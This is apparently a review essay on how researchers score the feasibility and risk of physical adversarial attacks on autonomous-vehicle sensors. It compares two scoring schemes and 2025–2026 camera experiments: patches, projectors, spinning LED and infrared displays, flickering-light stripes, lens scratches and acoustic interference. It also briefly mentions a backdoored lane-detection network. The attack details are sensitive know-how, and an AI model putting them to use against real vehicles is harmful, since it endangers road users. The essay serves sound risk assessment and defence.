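Researchers have already scored many of the published attacks. Two teams produced numerical scores, and their rankings are nearly opposite. *SoK: Security of the Image Processing Pipeline in Autonomous Vehicles* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024) gives its highest risk value to four attacks that use light, two of them with projectors. *Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles* (Chakraborty and Chen, 2024) ranks ordinary printed pictures first and projectors and lasers last. Both teams did the scoring themselves, but personal judgement explains less of the difference than what each team counted as an obstacle for the attacker.

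### Camera attacks on the Annex G scale

Kühr and colleagues collected 77 papers on the lens, image sensor, image processing and recognition software that together turn light into a list of objects. Of these, 35 deal with robustness to rain, flicker or noise, and 42 deal with security. In the first version of their paper, from September 2024, they report rating 35 attack papers but list 38 in their table. The correct number must be 38, because only four of the 42 security papers are purely about defences.

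The results depend on which papers the team selected. It left out generic adversarial patches because other surveys cover them, so the list has only a few printed patterns, but it included attacks on cameras from any field. Of the 38 papers, four are about fooling face recognition, one is about blinding drones, one from 2005 describes a room that stops people from filming, and one is about eavesdropping through smartphone cameras. A car's image sensor may well share the weakness that these papers exploit, but their experiments provide no evidence about harm on the road, so their impact ratings are guesses.

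The team rated feasibility using four of the five factors in Annex G of ISO/SAE 21434. It took the points for expertise and equipment directly from the standard. For knowledge, a black-box attack gets 0 points, a grey-box attack 5 and a white-box attack 11, the Annex G score for strictly confidential information. The team scored the window of opportunity by the distance at which the original experimenters had tested the attack. A range of up to 100 metres gets 0 points, under 10 metres 1 point, under 1 metre 4 points and under 10 centimetres 10 points. A remote attack on the software also gets 10, although the attack-vector method in the same annex ranks remote attackers as the most dangerous kind. The team reasoned that an attacker who wants to alter images inside the car usually has to break into another component first.

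Kühr and colleagues dropped elapsed time from the scoring because they thought it had little meaning for attacks that exploit properties of the hardware. But they kept the rating bands, so an attack still needs 25 points to be rated very low in feasibility, although the highest possible total falls from 57 to 38. This makes slow attacks look much easier. The patch optimised against one production model, which scored 31 in the worked example above, would lose its 17 points for time and move from very low to medium.

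The team rated impact on safety and on the operation of the vehicle, leaving out money and privacy. It also gave a higher impact to attacks whose outcome the attacker can choose. It then combined impact *I* and feasibility *F*, each a number from 1 to 4, into a risk value. With the two maximum values filled in, the printed formula is

*R* = max( round( *I* · *F* / 16 ) · 5, 1 )

This cannot produce the team's own results. The fraction never exceeds 1, so rounding turns it into 0 or 1, and the risk value can only be 1 or 5. The team's risk matrix contains every value from 1 to 5. Moving the 5 inside the rounding solves the problem:

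*R* = max( round( 5 · *I* · *F* / 16 ), 1 )

An attack with severe impact and medium feasibility has *I* = 4 and *F* = 3. The printed formula rounds 0.75 up to 1 and gives a risk of 5. The corrected formula rounds 3.75 to 4, which matches the matrix. It also reproduces the other fifteen cells if halves are rounded up. Python's standard rounding function turns 2.5 into 2, so it would get two of the cells wrong.

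Of the 38 attacks, 13 have a low risk (1 or 2), 12 a medium risk (3) and 13 a high risk (4 or 5).

| Kind of attack | Number | Risk values |
|---|---|---|
| Images from a projector or on a screen | 4 | 1, 3, 5, 5 |
| Light aimed at the camera or at an object | 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 |
| Flickering light that exploits the sensor's line-by-line readout | 7 | 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4 |
| Fixed prints, stickers and objects | 7 | 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 |
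| Sound or electromagnetic interference | 3 | 1, 1, 3 |
| Manipulated image data and other attacks on the software | 10 | 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 |

Ten of the 18 attacks with light have a high risk, compared with one of the seven with fixed objects. The comparison slightly understates the risk from fixed objects, because it leaves out two attacks in the last row that also start in the physical world. These attacks, on lane detection and on a network that drives the car directly, have risk values of 3 and 4.

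None of the four factors covers applicability, although the team's own experiment shows that it can matter a lot. Kühr and colleagues placed a stop sign ten metres from a test camera built from about $70 of hardware. They mounted an off-the-shelf laser rangefinder just below the sign and pointed it at the lens. The recognition software no longer found the sign. When they switched on high dynamic range, a mode that combines several exposures into one picture, the software found the sign again with a confidence of 0.99. It still mistook a building for a train, as it had without the mode, so high dynamic range did not remove all of the laser's effects.

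Car cameras commonly have this mode, so an analyst should not copy the list's risk value of 4 for a well-known 2015 blinding attack without testing the camera that will go into the vehicle. The same doubt applies to one of the two top-rated projector attacks, which its inventors tested with a Canon consumer camera. That camera's image sensor has about ten times the area of the one in an iPhone 8 Plus, which researchers have also used for such tests. Kühr and colleagues object to using either camera in place of automotive hardware, but they do not account for this in their scores.

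### Eight types of attack by effort, visibility and cost

Annex G has no factor for getting caught. Chakraborty and Chen gave visibility a third of the weight in their scheme because, unlike Annex G, they wanted to measure how likely someone is to use an attack in daily life. Their scheme does not consider harm. They reviewed 56 papers published from 2017 to 2023 at leading security, computer vision and machine learning venues, and considered only physical attacks that need no access to the inside of the vehicle. They sorted these attacks into eight types and scored each type rather than each paper.

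Their scheme has seven metrics. Four of them are the attacker's knowledge, the success rate, robustness to weather and light, and whether the experimenters tested a component, a simulation or a whole vehicle. The first scoring uses only the other three:

- Deployability, or how little effort it takes to set up the attack.
- Stealthiness, or how hard the set-up is to notice.
- The attacker's cost.

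Each metric is 1, 2/3 or 1/3, with 1 for whatever suits the attacker best. The score is the product of the three metrics.

| Type of attack | Deployability | Stealthiness | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed image | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Camouflage sticker over a whole object | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Specially shaped 3D object | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.33 |
| Electromagnetic interference | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.07 |
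| Projection | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |
| Laser or infrared light | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |
| Sound | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |

A printed picture of a pedestrian or a car ranks first because it costs almost nothing and can pass for a roadside advertisement. A patch looks like coloured noise and attracts more attention. Chakraborty and Chen call their values subjective and think proper ones would require a user study.

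They justify the multiplication with an assumption of independence. If *A* is the use of an attack and *R*₁ to *Rₙ* are its metrics, their formula is

*P*(*A* | *R*₁, …, *Rₙ*) = *P*(*A* | *R*₁) · … · *P*(*A* | *Rₙ*)

Even if the metrics vary independently, both among all attacks and among the attacks that people use, Bayes' rule gives the same product divided by *P*(*A*)ⁿ⁻¹, where *P*(*A*) is the likelihood of the attack before anyone looks at its metrics. If *P*(*A*) is the same for all eight types, the ranking does not change, but the scores are not probabilities. If they were, a score of 1 would mean that somebody is certain to put up a printed picture. The product makes more sense if attackers go ahead only when the effort, the exposure and the price are all acceptable, and each of the three deters its own share of attackers.

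Even on that reading, the hurdles should be separate, but in the table they overlap heavily. Deployability and stealthiness have the same value for seven of the eight types, and their correlation is 0.94. Cost is less closely correlated with them, at 0.56 and 0.45. Eight types on a three-step scale are too few for a proper statistical test, but the overlap has an obvious cause, since a tripod, a power supply and a tracking camera make a rig both hard to set up and easy to notice. Deployability also overlaps with cost because its definition includes materials, which the attacker has to pay for.

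The scores therefore nearly count deployability twice. Without stealthiness, printed images and patches tie at 1, camouflage stickers get 0.67, 3D objects 0.33, electromagnetic interference 0.22 and the last three types 0.11. The order stays the same apart from the tie at the top, but the ratio between the scores for a printed image and a laser shrinks from 27 to 9, so analysts can rely on the order much more than on the size of the gaps.

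The attack types are also broad. Chakraborty and Chen gave "laser or infrared light" the worst value for cost because they had in mind a LiDAR attack with about $10,000 of equipment. But the type also includes light that disturbs cameras, and Kühr and colleagues record one laser attack on cameras as needing only standard equipment and little skill. Sato and colleagues also expect the price of their roadside rig to fall. With the best value for cost, lasers would score 0.11 and overtake electromagnetic interference but not 3D objects.

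Leaving out the success rate makes the printed image attack look more feasible than it is. Chakraborty and Chen explain that software relying on cameras alone struggles to tell a flat picture from a real object. A car that also checks the distance with radar or LiDAR may ignore the picture, yet this type of attack has a score of 1 for every car.

### A projector against a sticker

Three papers appear in both studies. *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020) describes attacks that project images of people and other objects, *Rolling Colors* (2022) describes a laser that disrupts traffic light recognition, and *Poltergeist* (2021) describes sound that disrupts a camera's image stabiliser. Both teams also cite 2018 work on stickers for road signs, published in two papers by largely the same people.

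| Attack | Feasibility in Kühr and colleagues | Risk value in Kühr and colleagues | Score of its type in Chakraborty and Chen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected phantoms | High | 5 | 0.04 |
| Laser against traffic light recognition | Medium | 4 | 0.04 |
| Stickers on road signs | Low | 2 | 0.67 |
| Sound against the image stabiliser | Low or very low | 1 | 0.04 |

The teams agree only about acoustic sensors. Their disagreement about cameras, LiDAR and radar is just as clear in the feasibility column, so differences in impact do not explain it. The points behind two of the ratings show the cause.

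| Attack | Knowledge | Equipment | Distance | Expertise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected phantoms | black-box (0) | specialised (4) | under 100 m (0) | expert (6) | 10 |
| Stickers on road signs | white-box (11) | standard (0) | under 10 m (1) | multiple experts (8) | 20 |

Of the stickers' 20 points, 11 are for white-box knowledge. Annex G intends those points for closely held company secrets, but the researchers had full access to the network because it was their own. If the same stickers also fool the network in a production car, the attacker needs no confidential information, so the total falls to 9 and feasibility is high. The projector's score also depends on a generous choice. It gets 0 points for window of opportunity because its operator can be far from the car, but the operator has to be there with the projector running when the car passes. An analyst who considers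 timing as well as access might well rate that as difficult and add 10 points, which would raise the projector's score to 20 and make its feasibility low.

With these two changes, the projector and the stickers swap places, and Kühr and colleagues' scale produces Chakraborty and Chen's ranking. Both changes concern environment modification. Stickers take knowledge to design but work unattended, whereas a projector needs little knowledge of the car but a lot of presence at the scene. The projector therefore rates as more feasible on a scale that counts required knowledge against an attack and measures only distance, while the stickers rate as more feasible on one that ignores knowledge and counts visible equipment against an attack.

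Chakraborty and Chen plan to add their four unused metrics, including knowledge, but this will probably not reconcile the rankings. A patch currently scores 18 times as high as a projection, and one more metric can change that ratio by at most a factor of 3. Even if a patch got the worst value for knowledge and a projection the best, the patch would still score 0.22 to the projection's 0.04. The order would change only if at least three of the four new metrics counted against the patch.

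In *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024) offer some support for rating patches as less feasible because they require knowledge of the target model. They expect the AI components in vehicles to be proprietary, so attackers would not know how they work inside unless someone leaked them. They also say that targeted attacks, which aim for one particular wrong answer, transfer less well to unknown models than attacks that accept any wrong answer. A sticker that makes a stop sign disappear should therefore be easier to transfer than one that turns it into a yield sign. Kühr and colleagues rate the impact of targeted attacks higher but do not rate their feasibility lower, so their risk values for these attacks are probably a little too high.

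The feasibility of using a plain printed picture is not in dispute. Kühr and colleagues did not rate this attack, but it would score about 1 point on their scale because it needs no inside knowledge, special equipment or expertise. That would make it even more feasible than the projector attack. The disagreement is over computed patterns, and it again depends on whether they transfer to the car in question. Until someone tests that, the 20 points for stickers and the score of 0.67 are equally hard to defend.

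### Attacks on other sensors

Most of this work is on cameras. Chakraborty and Chen cite a count in which about 60 per cent of attacks on autonomous vehicles targeted cameras. Khan and colleagues have a more even sample, though they do not score feasibility. They began with 124 candidate papers and kept 48 from 2019 to 2025, of which 17 are on cameras, 17 on LiDAR, 7 on radar and 7 on sensor fusion.

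They conclude that camera attacks mostly use physical objects, while attacks on LiDAR and radar depend on interference with the sensor. Their table supports this for cameras, where 14 of the 17 studies use objects, and reasonably well for radar, where five of the seven use signals. It doesn't support the conclusion for LiDAR, where eight of the 17 studies use objects, such as cargo on a car's roof, and nine use signals. An analyst who gives LiDAR attacks a low feasibility rating because lasers are hard to aim would overlook almost half of the published attacks.

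Camera attacks may also seem easy partly because of how researchers work. Khan and colleagues point out that camera studies tend to combine the black-box setting with free public image collections. Testing a LiDAR attack often requires a LiDAR and a laser. A large number of black-box camera papers therefore partly reflects the low cost of producing them. Most of the 48 studies evaluated their attacks on recorded data or in simulation, and only some went on to physical tests.

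Sensor fusion is the usual reason given for lowering a rating, because an attacker who fools the camera must still fool the radar or LiDAR, but there is less evidence for this than one would expect. Sixteen of the 48 papers recommend fusion as a defence, and Khan and colleagues complain that the papers often give no proof that it would stop the attack they describe. Khan and colleagues also combined an infrared attack on a camera with LiDAR spoofing to create a phantom object that both sensors detected, although only in a digital simulation. To justify a lower rating for fusion, an analyst needs a test of the fusion software in that particular car.

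### How close the experiments come to real traffic

A score can look equally firm whether it comes from a laboratory bench or a test track. Fernández Llorca and colleagues, a group of 12 from research institutes, universities and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, propose four levels of concreteness to keep the two apart:

- Level I: somebody has demonstrated the weakness on a kind of AI that vehicles use, but in an unrelated task such as face detection.
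- Level II: the demonstration involves a relevant task, such as classifying traffic signs.
- Level III: experiments also show the weakness in a vehicle or a similar testbed.
- Level IV: there is a report of the weakness affecting an autonomous vehicle on the road.

An attack can be at level III or IV even if no one has studied it at the lower levels. The four face-recognition papers in Kühr and colleagues' list are at level I on this scale. Two of them still have a risk value of 3, the same as several attacks designed for vehicles.

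Fernández Llorca and colleagues sorted a selection of attacks in 2024 and placed most of them at level II. Level III contained altered traffic signs and a backdoor in a lane-detection network. A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker plants during training and later triggers with a chosen pattern. This one was tested on a small model vehicle. The LiDAR attacks were all placed at level II, but Sato and colleagues have since run a crash test with a real vehicle, which makes that rating out of date.

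Level IV contained no known attacks, only incidents that were probably accidental, including a Tesla's collision with a truck. Whether such incidents belong there depends on the definition, which is a reported vulnerability that affects a vehicle on the road in the text, but an exploit that somebody has used on the road in the figure caption. The billboard stop sign that made Andy Weedman's Tesla brake would meet only the first definition. That definition is more useful for rating feasibility, because even an accident can prove that a printed image at the roadside is enough to affect a vehicle.

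The levels measure how good the evidence is, which should be kept separate from how easy the attack would be. Chakraborty and Chen have a nearly identical metric for the level of testing, which they have not used but intend to multiply into the score. That would be a mistake, because an attack that nobody had tried on a whole vehicle would score lower for that reason alone, and its score would rise once someone ran the test, even if the attack had not become any easier. An analyst would do better to write the level next to the rating, for example "high, level II".

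*A qualitative AI security risk assessment of autonomous vehicles* (Grosse and Alahi, 2024) covers far more papers, over 170. Both researchers also worked on the four levels. They assess how exposed a system is to an attack and how severe the consequences would be, for backdoors, privacy breaches and model copying as well as adversarial examples. Their measures are qualitative, so they can't be compared with the scores above. They reach a similar conclusion about the research, which they say needs more realistic evaluations, a better balance between sensors, and more work on whole systems and on whether attacks transfer from one model to another.

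All these reviews can only assess attacks that somebody has published. Kühr and colleagues found no attack or defence that considers the colour filter in front of the image sensor, even though car cameras often have special filters. The lack of a score for such attacks does not mean that they are infeasible. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, instead start with a reference architecture for a vehicle's vision system and derive the threats from it, which gives an analyst a reason to consider parts that no researcher has attacked yet.

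### Scores and gaps for each sensor

The gaps are largest for sensors other than cameras and LiDAR. Chakraborty and Chen include radar spoofing in their scope, but none of their eight types covers radio signals. Their "sound" type covers sound directed at a camera, not at ultrasonic parking sensors or microphones. The four studies in the table contain no ratings for either of those sensors. Specially shaped objects appear in two rows because they can deceive both cameras and LiDAR.

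| Sensor | Kühr and colleagues: risk value, 1 to 5 | Chakraborty and Chen: likelihood of use, up to 1 | Khan and colleagues: studies and typical attacker | Fernández Llorca and colleagues: level reached by 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 38 attacks: 13 low, 12 medium, 13 high | Printed image 1; patch 0.67; camouflage 0.44; 3D object 0.33; projection, laser and sound 0.04 each | 17 studies, 14 with objects; most of the black-box attacks | III for deliberate attacks; IV for probable accidents |
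| LiDAR | No separate rating | 3D object 0.33; electromagnetic interference 0.07; laser 0.04 | 17 studies, 8 with objects and 9 with signals; mostly white-box | II |
| Radar | Empty | Empty | 7 studies, 2 with objects and 5 with signals; mostly white-box | Empty |
| Ultrasonic sensor | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Microphone | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |

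## Experiments on cameras

For cameras, the scoring studies did not settle whether a computed pattern also fools a car whose software the attacker has never seen, or how much work it takes to use a light source at the roadside. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 help answer both questions. Most of them report the share of video frames that the software got wrong, which is not a collision rate.

### Printed patches and altered signs

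To compute a patch, an attacker gives a neural network a picture that contains the pattern and changes the pattern in small steps, keeping whatever makes the network more confident in the wrong answer. The result often fails once it leaves the computer. Chi, Msahli and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems in the Physical World*, list the causes, which include colours lost in printing, bad placement, changing light and the changing angle of a moving car. Attackers therefore optimise the pattern *δ* for many random variations of the scene *x* at once:

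min 𝔼[ *L*( *ω*(*x* + *δ*) ) ]

Here *ω* is a random change in size, angle or brightness, *L* is a number that falls as the network's output gets closer to the one the attacker wants, and 𝔼 is the average over these changes. The patch works under the changes the attacker thought of, but may not work under others.

The networks in most commercial vehicles are black boxes, as Chi and colleagues point out, so an attacker usually has to develop an attack on a public network and rely on it transferring to the vehicle's network.

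Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, tested this with pictures that look less odd than the usual coloured noise. They used an image generator to draw objects that sign-recognition software reads as a stop sign or a 5 km/h speed limit. One of the objects has a ghost painted on it. They printed the pictures as 60-centimetre posters and filmed them outdoors at distances from 30 metres down to zero, with a camera configured like those in Baidu's Apollo system. The table gives the share of frames in which the software reported the false sign. Lux is the unit for light falling on a surface.

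| False sign | Sunny, about 18,000 lux | Cloudy, about 7,000 lux | Night, about 80 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 85.4% | 74.7% | 47.8% |
| 5 km/h limit | 97.7% | 98.8% | 96.6% |

Ma and colleagues suspect that poor visibility weakened the stop sign at night, though this doesn't explain why the speed limit was almost unaffected.

The researchers computed the pictures on one public detector, YOLO v5, and tested the stop-sign poster on six others on a sunny day, from straight ahead. Average success rates ranged from 64 per cent on YOLO v4 to 100 per cent on Faster R-CNN. Success depended mostly on distance. YOLO v4 detected the false sign in every frame up to 10 metres, but in only 17 per cent of frames between 25 and 30 metres.

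In a digital comparison, an older kind of patch transferred far less well to other detectors. It fooled the detector used to design it in 98.6 per cent of cases, but seven others in only 0.5 to 20.4 per cent. Transfer therefore depends heavily on how the attacker makes the pattern, and a low rating based on the older patches is probably out of date. Two production cars also showed the new pictures as signs on their displays.

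Hiding an object from a detector is harder than making it detect one that isn't there, because a car that detects a person even briefly may brake. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes a test in which a car with a camera drove towards a pedestrian with an A4 sheet on their chest. When the sheet was blank, a small version of YOLO v4 recognised the person with over 90 per cent confidence. With the patch on the sheet, the model missed the person throughout the last 4 metres, for more than two seconds.

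The car must have averaged less than 2 metres per second, or about 7 km/h. At 50 km/h it would cover those 4 metres in 0.3 seconds, too little time to brake with or without the patch. The test is much better evidence of a threat to slow manoeuvres, such as parking, than of a threat to pedestrians in traffic.

Some patches go on the road itself. Gupta and Passerone describe a pattern that looks like dirt on the asphalt and makes a lane-centring system steer to the left. They also describe posters on the road that detection software detects as obstacles. An attacker can put up a poster beside the road in a quiet moment, but has to stop the traffic or wait for a gap to lay one in a lane, so the window of opportunity is narrower.

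Attackers can also make a patch less conspicuous. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) moves the pattern to the edge of the sign, away from the digits and arrows that drivers look at. Gupta and Passerone mention retroreflective patches that show up only in headlights at night.

Ma's results justify giving no points for knowledge or equipment when the attacker wants to create a false sign. Computing one picture took 27 minutes on a single data-centre graphics processor. The results are weaker evidence for rating expertise and elapsed time, since those 27 minutes don't include inventing the method. It is also unclear how long a poster would stay up, because people might find it out of place. Of 121 people whom Ma and colleagues asked, 21 per cent took the pictures for real signs and 41 per cent thought such an image likely to appear in daily life.

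### Projected and displayed images

A projector changes the look of a sign by adding light to it. If the surroundings supply an amount of light *a*, the projector supplies *p*, and the sign reflects a share *r*, the camera receives an amount proportional to

*r*(*a* + *p*)

The attack's strength depends on *p*/*a*, the ratio of projected light to ambient light. A projector that doubles a sign's brightness at 80 lux, the night-time level in Ma's tests, increases it by less than half a per cent at 18,000 lux. The projector can only add light, so the attacker has to find a pattern that works without darkening any part of the sign.

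The camera's position also affects whether an attack works. *CAPAA* (2025) notes that projected patterns may fail when the camera moves or when something blocks part of the beam. *VIPA* (2026) tries to compute patterns that keep working from other viewpoints, but it targets image classifiers in general and does not include a vehicle test. Because a moving car's viewpoint changes constantly, an analyst should not apply a success rate measured with a fixed camera to it.

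A display emits its own light and depends less on the surface behind it. Gupta and Passerone describe electronic displays that show fake pedestrians, vehicles or speed limits, and can make a car brake or drive too fast. Such a picture doesn't have to exploit any particular network, because it looks like the real object.

In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) put a less obvious display in front of a stop sign. Coloured LEDs on a spinning arm draw a picture in the air when the arm turns fast enough. The display is nearly transparent when the LEDs are off. Shops and events use such displays for advertising.

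Blue, cyan and magenta circles made the software misread the sign in every frame at distances of 5, 10, 15 and 20 metres. Red, green and yellow circles gave inconsistent results. A red circle never worked at 5 metres and always worked at 20, and its success rate at 10 metres ranged from 42 to 99 per cent, depending on the circle's brightness. The attacker needs no knowledge of the network but has to test colours on something similar.

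The display scores few points for equipment because anyone can buy one. The window of opportunity depends on the mounting. An attacker who can fix the display and its battery to the sign needs one visit, whereas a projector needs a power supply, a clear line of sight to the sign and, usually, darkness. The test did not show how soon a driver would report a glowing blue circle on a stop sign.

### Blinding and infrared light

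Blinding is the crudest light attack. A strong beam into the lens saturates the image sensor and turns part of the picture uniformly white. According to the 2024 review by Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, these attacks are uncontrolled and temporary, and usually cause a loss of service. The attacker needs almost no knowledge of the neural network, but must keep the beam on a small lens in a moving car.

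The high dynamic range mode that restored a blinded test camera's view in that review can itself be attacked. If a camera takes several exposures one after another and merges them, an attacker can pulse a light so that it reaches some exposures and not others. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (2026) tested this on a comma 3X, a driver-assistance device that runs the open-source software openpilot. In three trials, the attack made the picture 64 to 73 per cent brighter and put a dark horizontal band across it.

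The car was parked, and the light source stood 3 metres directly in front of the camera at a height of 1.5 metres. On a road, that spot would be in the car's own lane. The result suggests that high dynamic range is not a complete defence, but it does not justify lowering the points for the window of opportunity.

*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) avoids the aiming problem by altering the camera's transparent cover. The attacker engraves a computed pattern of scratches, which spreads the headlights of another vehicle into a bright streak that hides that vehicle. The attack needs no power, and the attacker doesn't have to be present when it takes effect. However, the attacker needs physical access to the camera of each target car, and the effect is strongest when the headlights shine almost straight into the lens. The cameras were stationary in the tests.

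Infrared light allows subtler attacks because typical image sensors respond to wavelengths of 780 to 1,000 nanometres, which people can't see. A filter can block this light, but many manufacturers leave the filter out because it makes the camera worse in the dark.

Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, built a projector for less than $50 from an infrared lamp and a printed transparent film. It measures about 10 by 10 by 20 centimetres, small enough to hide behind a bush. They placed it 2 metres from a sign and used ten patterns for each of five goals, such as making a speed limit look like a lower one or a stop sign look like a speed limit.

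| Test | Share of successful patterns or frames, lowest and highest of the five goals |
|---|---|
| Standing camera, indoors, 1,000 lux | 100% |
| Standing camera, outdoors, 1,000 lux | 80 to 100% |
| Driving past at 10 km/h | 79.8 to 99.4% |
| Driving past at 30 km/h | 84.4 to 98.0% |

The attacker in this study can submit pictures to a network and read its confidence scores, but doesn't know the network's inner workings. In simulation, a pattern computed on one network fooled a different one in 56 to 77 per cent of cases. The attack is therefore a threat even to cars whose networks the attacker doesn't know, though it won't work reliably.

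Daylight is a more serious obstacle. The 12-watt lamp worked up to 1,100 lux, and a 5-watt lamp only up to 300 lux. When Zimmer and colleagues simulated brighter surroundings, the success rate for making speed limit signs register as the lowest limit fell from 92 per cent at 2,000 lux to 41 per cent at 4,000 lux. The cloudy day in Ma's study had 7,000 lux. The device is therefore suited to dusk, night and covered car parks. Headlights interfere little, because regulations limit them to about 22 lux on a sign 2 metres high and 9 metres away.

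Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues also built an infrared version of their spinning display, which they can switch on remotely for a chosen car. It depends on the camera's exposure time *t*, which must be at least as long as one turn of the arm:

*t* ≥ 1/*f*

where *f* is the number of turns per second. With an exposure of a thousandth of a second, the arm would have to turn 1,000 times a second. Cameras shorten their exposure automatically in bright light, so this attack also fails on a sunny day, even if the LEDs are bright enough.

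Indoors and in night tests with real headlights, the 30-centimetre display often succeeded in every frame of a 30-second video. At distances up to 15 metres, one network misread the stop sign in at least 41 per cent of frames when the display was at the computed position, but in at most 1.2 per cent when it covered the letter S. The team then fixed a 15-centimetre version to a 30 km/h sign with magnets and drove towards it five times in an indoor car park, at up to 10 km/h. Five of seven networks misread the sign in at least 58 per cent of frames on every drive. The other two misread it in 23 to 64 per cent.

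An infrared filter on the same image sensor cut the success rate from 100 per cent to zero. Whether the vehicle's camera has this filter therefore matters more than any of the five rating factors, and the manufacturer can look it up. If there is no filter, the two studies support assigning few points for knowledge and window of opportunity, because both devices run unattended after a short visit. Neither study tested a production car's camera or a speed above 30 km/h.

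### Flickering light and line-by-line readout

Most car cameras read their image sensor one row at a time, so each row records a slightly different moment. A lamp that flickers too fast for people to notice is on during some rows and off during others, which leaves stripes across the picture. *Invisible Perturbations* (2020) used this effect to mislead image recognition with modulated LED lamps.

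If the sensor starts a new row every *s* seconds and exposes each for a time *t*, row number *v* collects the lamp's average output over its own exposure:

*g*(*v*) = (1/*t*) ∫ *f*(*u*) d*u*, from *u* = *vs* to *u* = *vs* + *t*

where *f*(*u*) is the lamp's brightness at time *u*. Short exposures give sharp stripes. If the exposure lasts exactly one flicker cycle, or several, every row collects the same amount and the stripes disappear. Exposure control thus has the opposite effect here from its effect on the spinning display. Bright surroundings shorten the exposure and sharpen the stripes, but they also drown out the lamp.

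Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, aimed to keep the stripes in the same place on a sign while a car approaches. The lamp that produces them has to repeat its signal at exactly the camera's frame rate, or the stripes drift through the image. If the camera reads its rows 20 microseconds apart, a timing error of 100 microseconds would move the stripes by five rows with each frame. The sign also moves and grows in the image as the car gets closer, so a separate device tracks the car and adjusts the lamp.

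This version caused wrong readings in up to 94 per cent of frames outdoors, with a camera from Apollo's reference design, but the attacker could not choose the wrong answer. To choose it, the attacker must also time the lamp to the start of each frame. Guo and colleagues detected the start of each frame with a sensor clamped to the camera's power cable, which raised the success rate to as much as 97 per cent. They suggest that a dishonest mechanic could install the sensor.

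Laser attacks on traffic-light recognition use the same row-by-row effect and, as *Fool the Stoplight* (2025) points out, also need synchronisation and tracking.

Guo's lamp attack requires knowledge of the camera's focal length, sensor size, resolution and frame rate, as well as access to the recognition network, at least as a program to run. Data sheets may supply the camera details, so knowledge of the camera receives low points. The experiment supports high points for expertise, equipment and the window of opportunity, especially for the version that requires access to the car. It does not show whether stripes computed on a public network would work without access to the real one. A camera that exposes all rows at once would not record the stripes.

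### Sound against the image stabiliser

A stabilised camera detects shaking with a small motion sensor and shifts its lens or image sensor to compensate. Sound at the motion sensor's resonant frequency makes the motion sensor vibrate and register camera movement that did not happen. The stabiliser then compensates for this false movement, which blurs the image.

*Poltergeist*, the 2021 attack that both scoring studies placed near the bottom, used ultrasound. In *Giving AI a Headache*, Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren and colleagues (2026) report that the attack stopped object detectors from classifying objects in nearly 100 per cent of cases, but worked only at short range because ultrasound fades quickly in air. They therefore tried tones of up to 200 hertz, which travel farther and bend around obstacles.

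The experiment used an office webcam without a stabiliser, bolted to a loudspeaker. The webcam filmed 100 pictures on a monitor for three seconds at each frequency. Tones of 20 to 30 and 155 to 180 hertz reduced the detection rate by almost 10 per cent, and other frequencies had little effect. Because the webcam was attached to the speaker, much of the vibration probably reached it through the mount rather than the air. The experiment shows that shaking a camera makes detection somewhat worse, but its results cannot be used to estimate the range of the attack.

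Sound could be more useful as a trigger. *SwitchPatch* (2025) mentions TPatch, a printed patch that misleads driving software only while sound disturbs the camera. Such a patch would suit an attacker targeting one victim, but the attacker would again have to be present with a sound source.

Drones and other devices with cameras on motorised mounts are more exposed. *Banshee* (2026) describes using sound to swing such a camera far enough that it follows the wrong object. One of its suggested defences would also suit a stabilised car camera. Software can estimate the camera's movement from its pictures and compare the estimate with the motion sensor's readings, since the two diverge under attack.

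An analyst should first check whether the vehicle's camera has a stabiliser. If it does, the ultrasound results are evidence that an attack can affect the picture. However, the attack's short range justifies a high number of points for window of opportunity, and the attacker must find the resonant frequency for that camera model. These results do not support a high feasibility rating for a car in traffic.

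### Single frames and a moving car

How useful a given success rate is depends on the attacker's goal. Suppose an attack has an 80 per cent chance of working in each frame, independently of the others. Over ten frames, a false sign is practically certain to appear at least once, but the chance of hiding a real sign throughout is only 0.8¹⁰, or 11 per cent. Real frames are not independent, because a bad angle or a reflection lasts for a while, so long runs of success and of failure are both more likely than they would be if frames were independent.

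Tracking software, which ignores brief or inconsistent detections, would probably help against the spinning infrared display. With one pattern on the 30 km/h sign, a network misread 2 per cent of frames at 5 metres, 99.5 per cent at 10, 41 per cent at 15 and 84 per cent at 20, and its most common misreading switched between "keep right" and "no vehicles". Guo and colleagues worried about unstable readings in their own attack, since a system that notices them can hand control back to the driver or stop safely.

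Distance matters for a similar reason. In ten simulated approaches, a car stopped for Ma's false stop sign every time and never for the older designs. The software recognised one of the older designs from only about 15 metres, too late to affect the driving. A display that hides a real sign at 10 to 20 metres but not at 5 metres may still be dangerous, because a car at 50 km/h covers the last 5 metres in less than 0.4 seconds.

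An attack that reliably causes perception errors may still not change how the car drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work in which attacks made a detector miss over 70 per cent of objects but did not affect the complete system, which included tracking, planning and control. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) notes that only some patches lead to unsafe driving.

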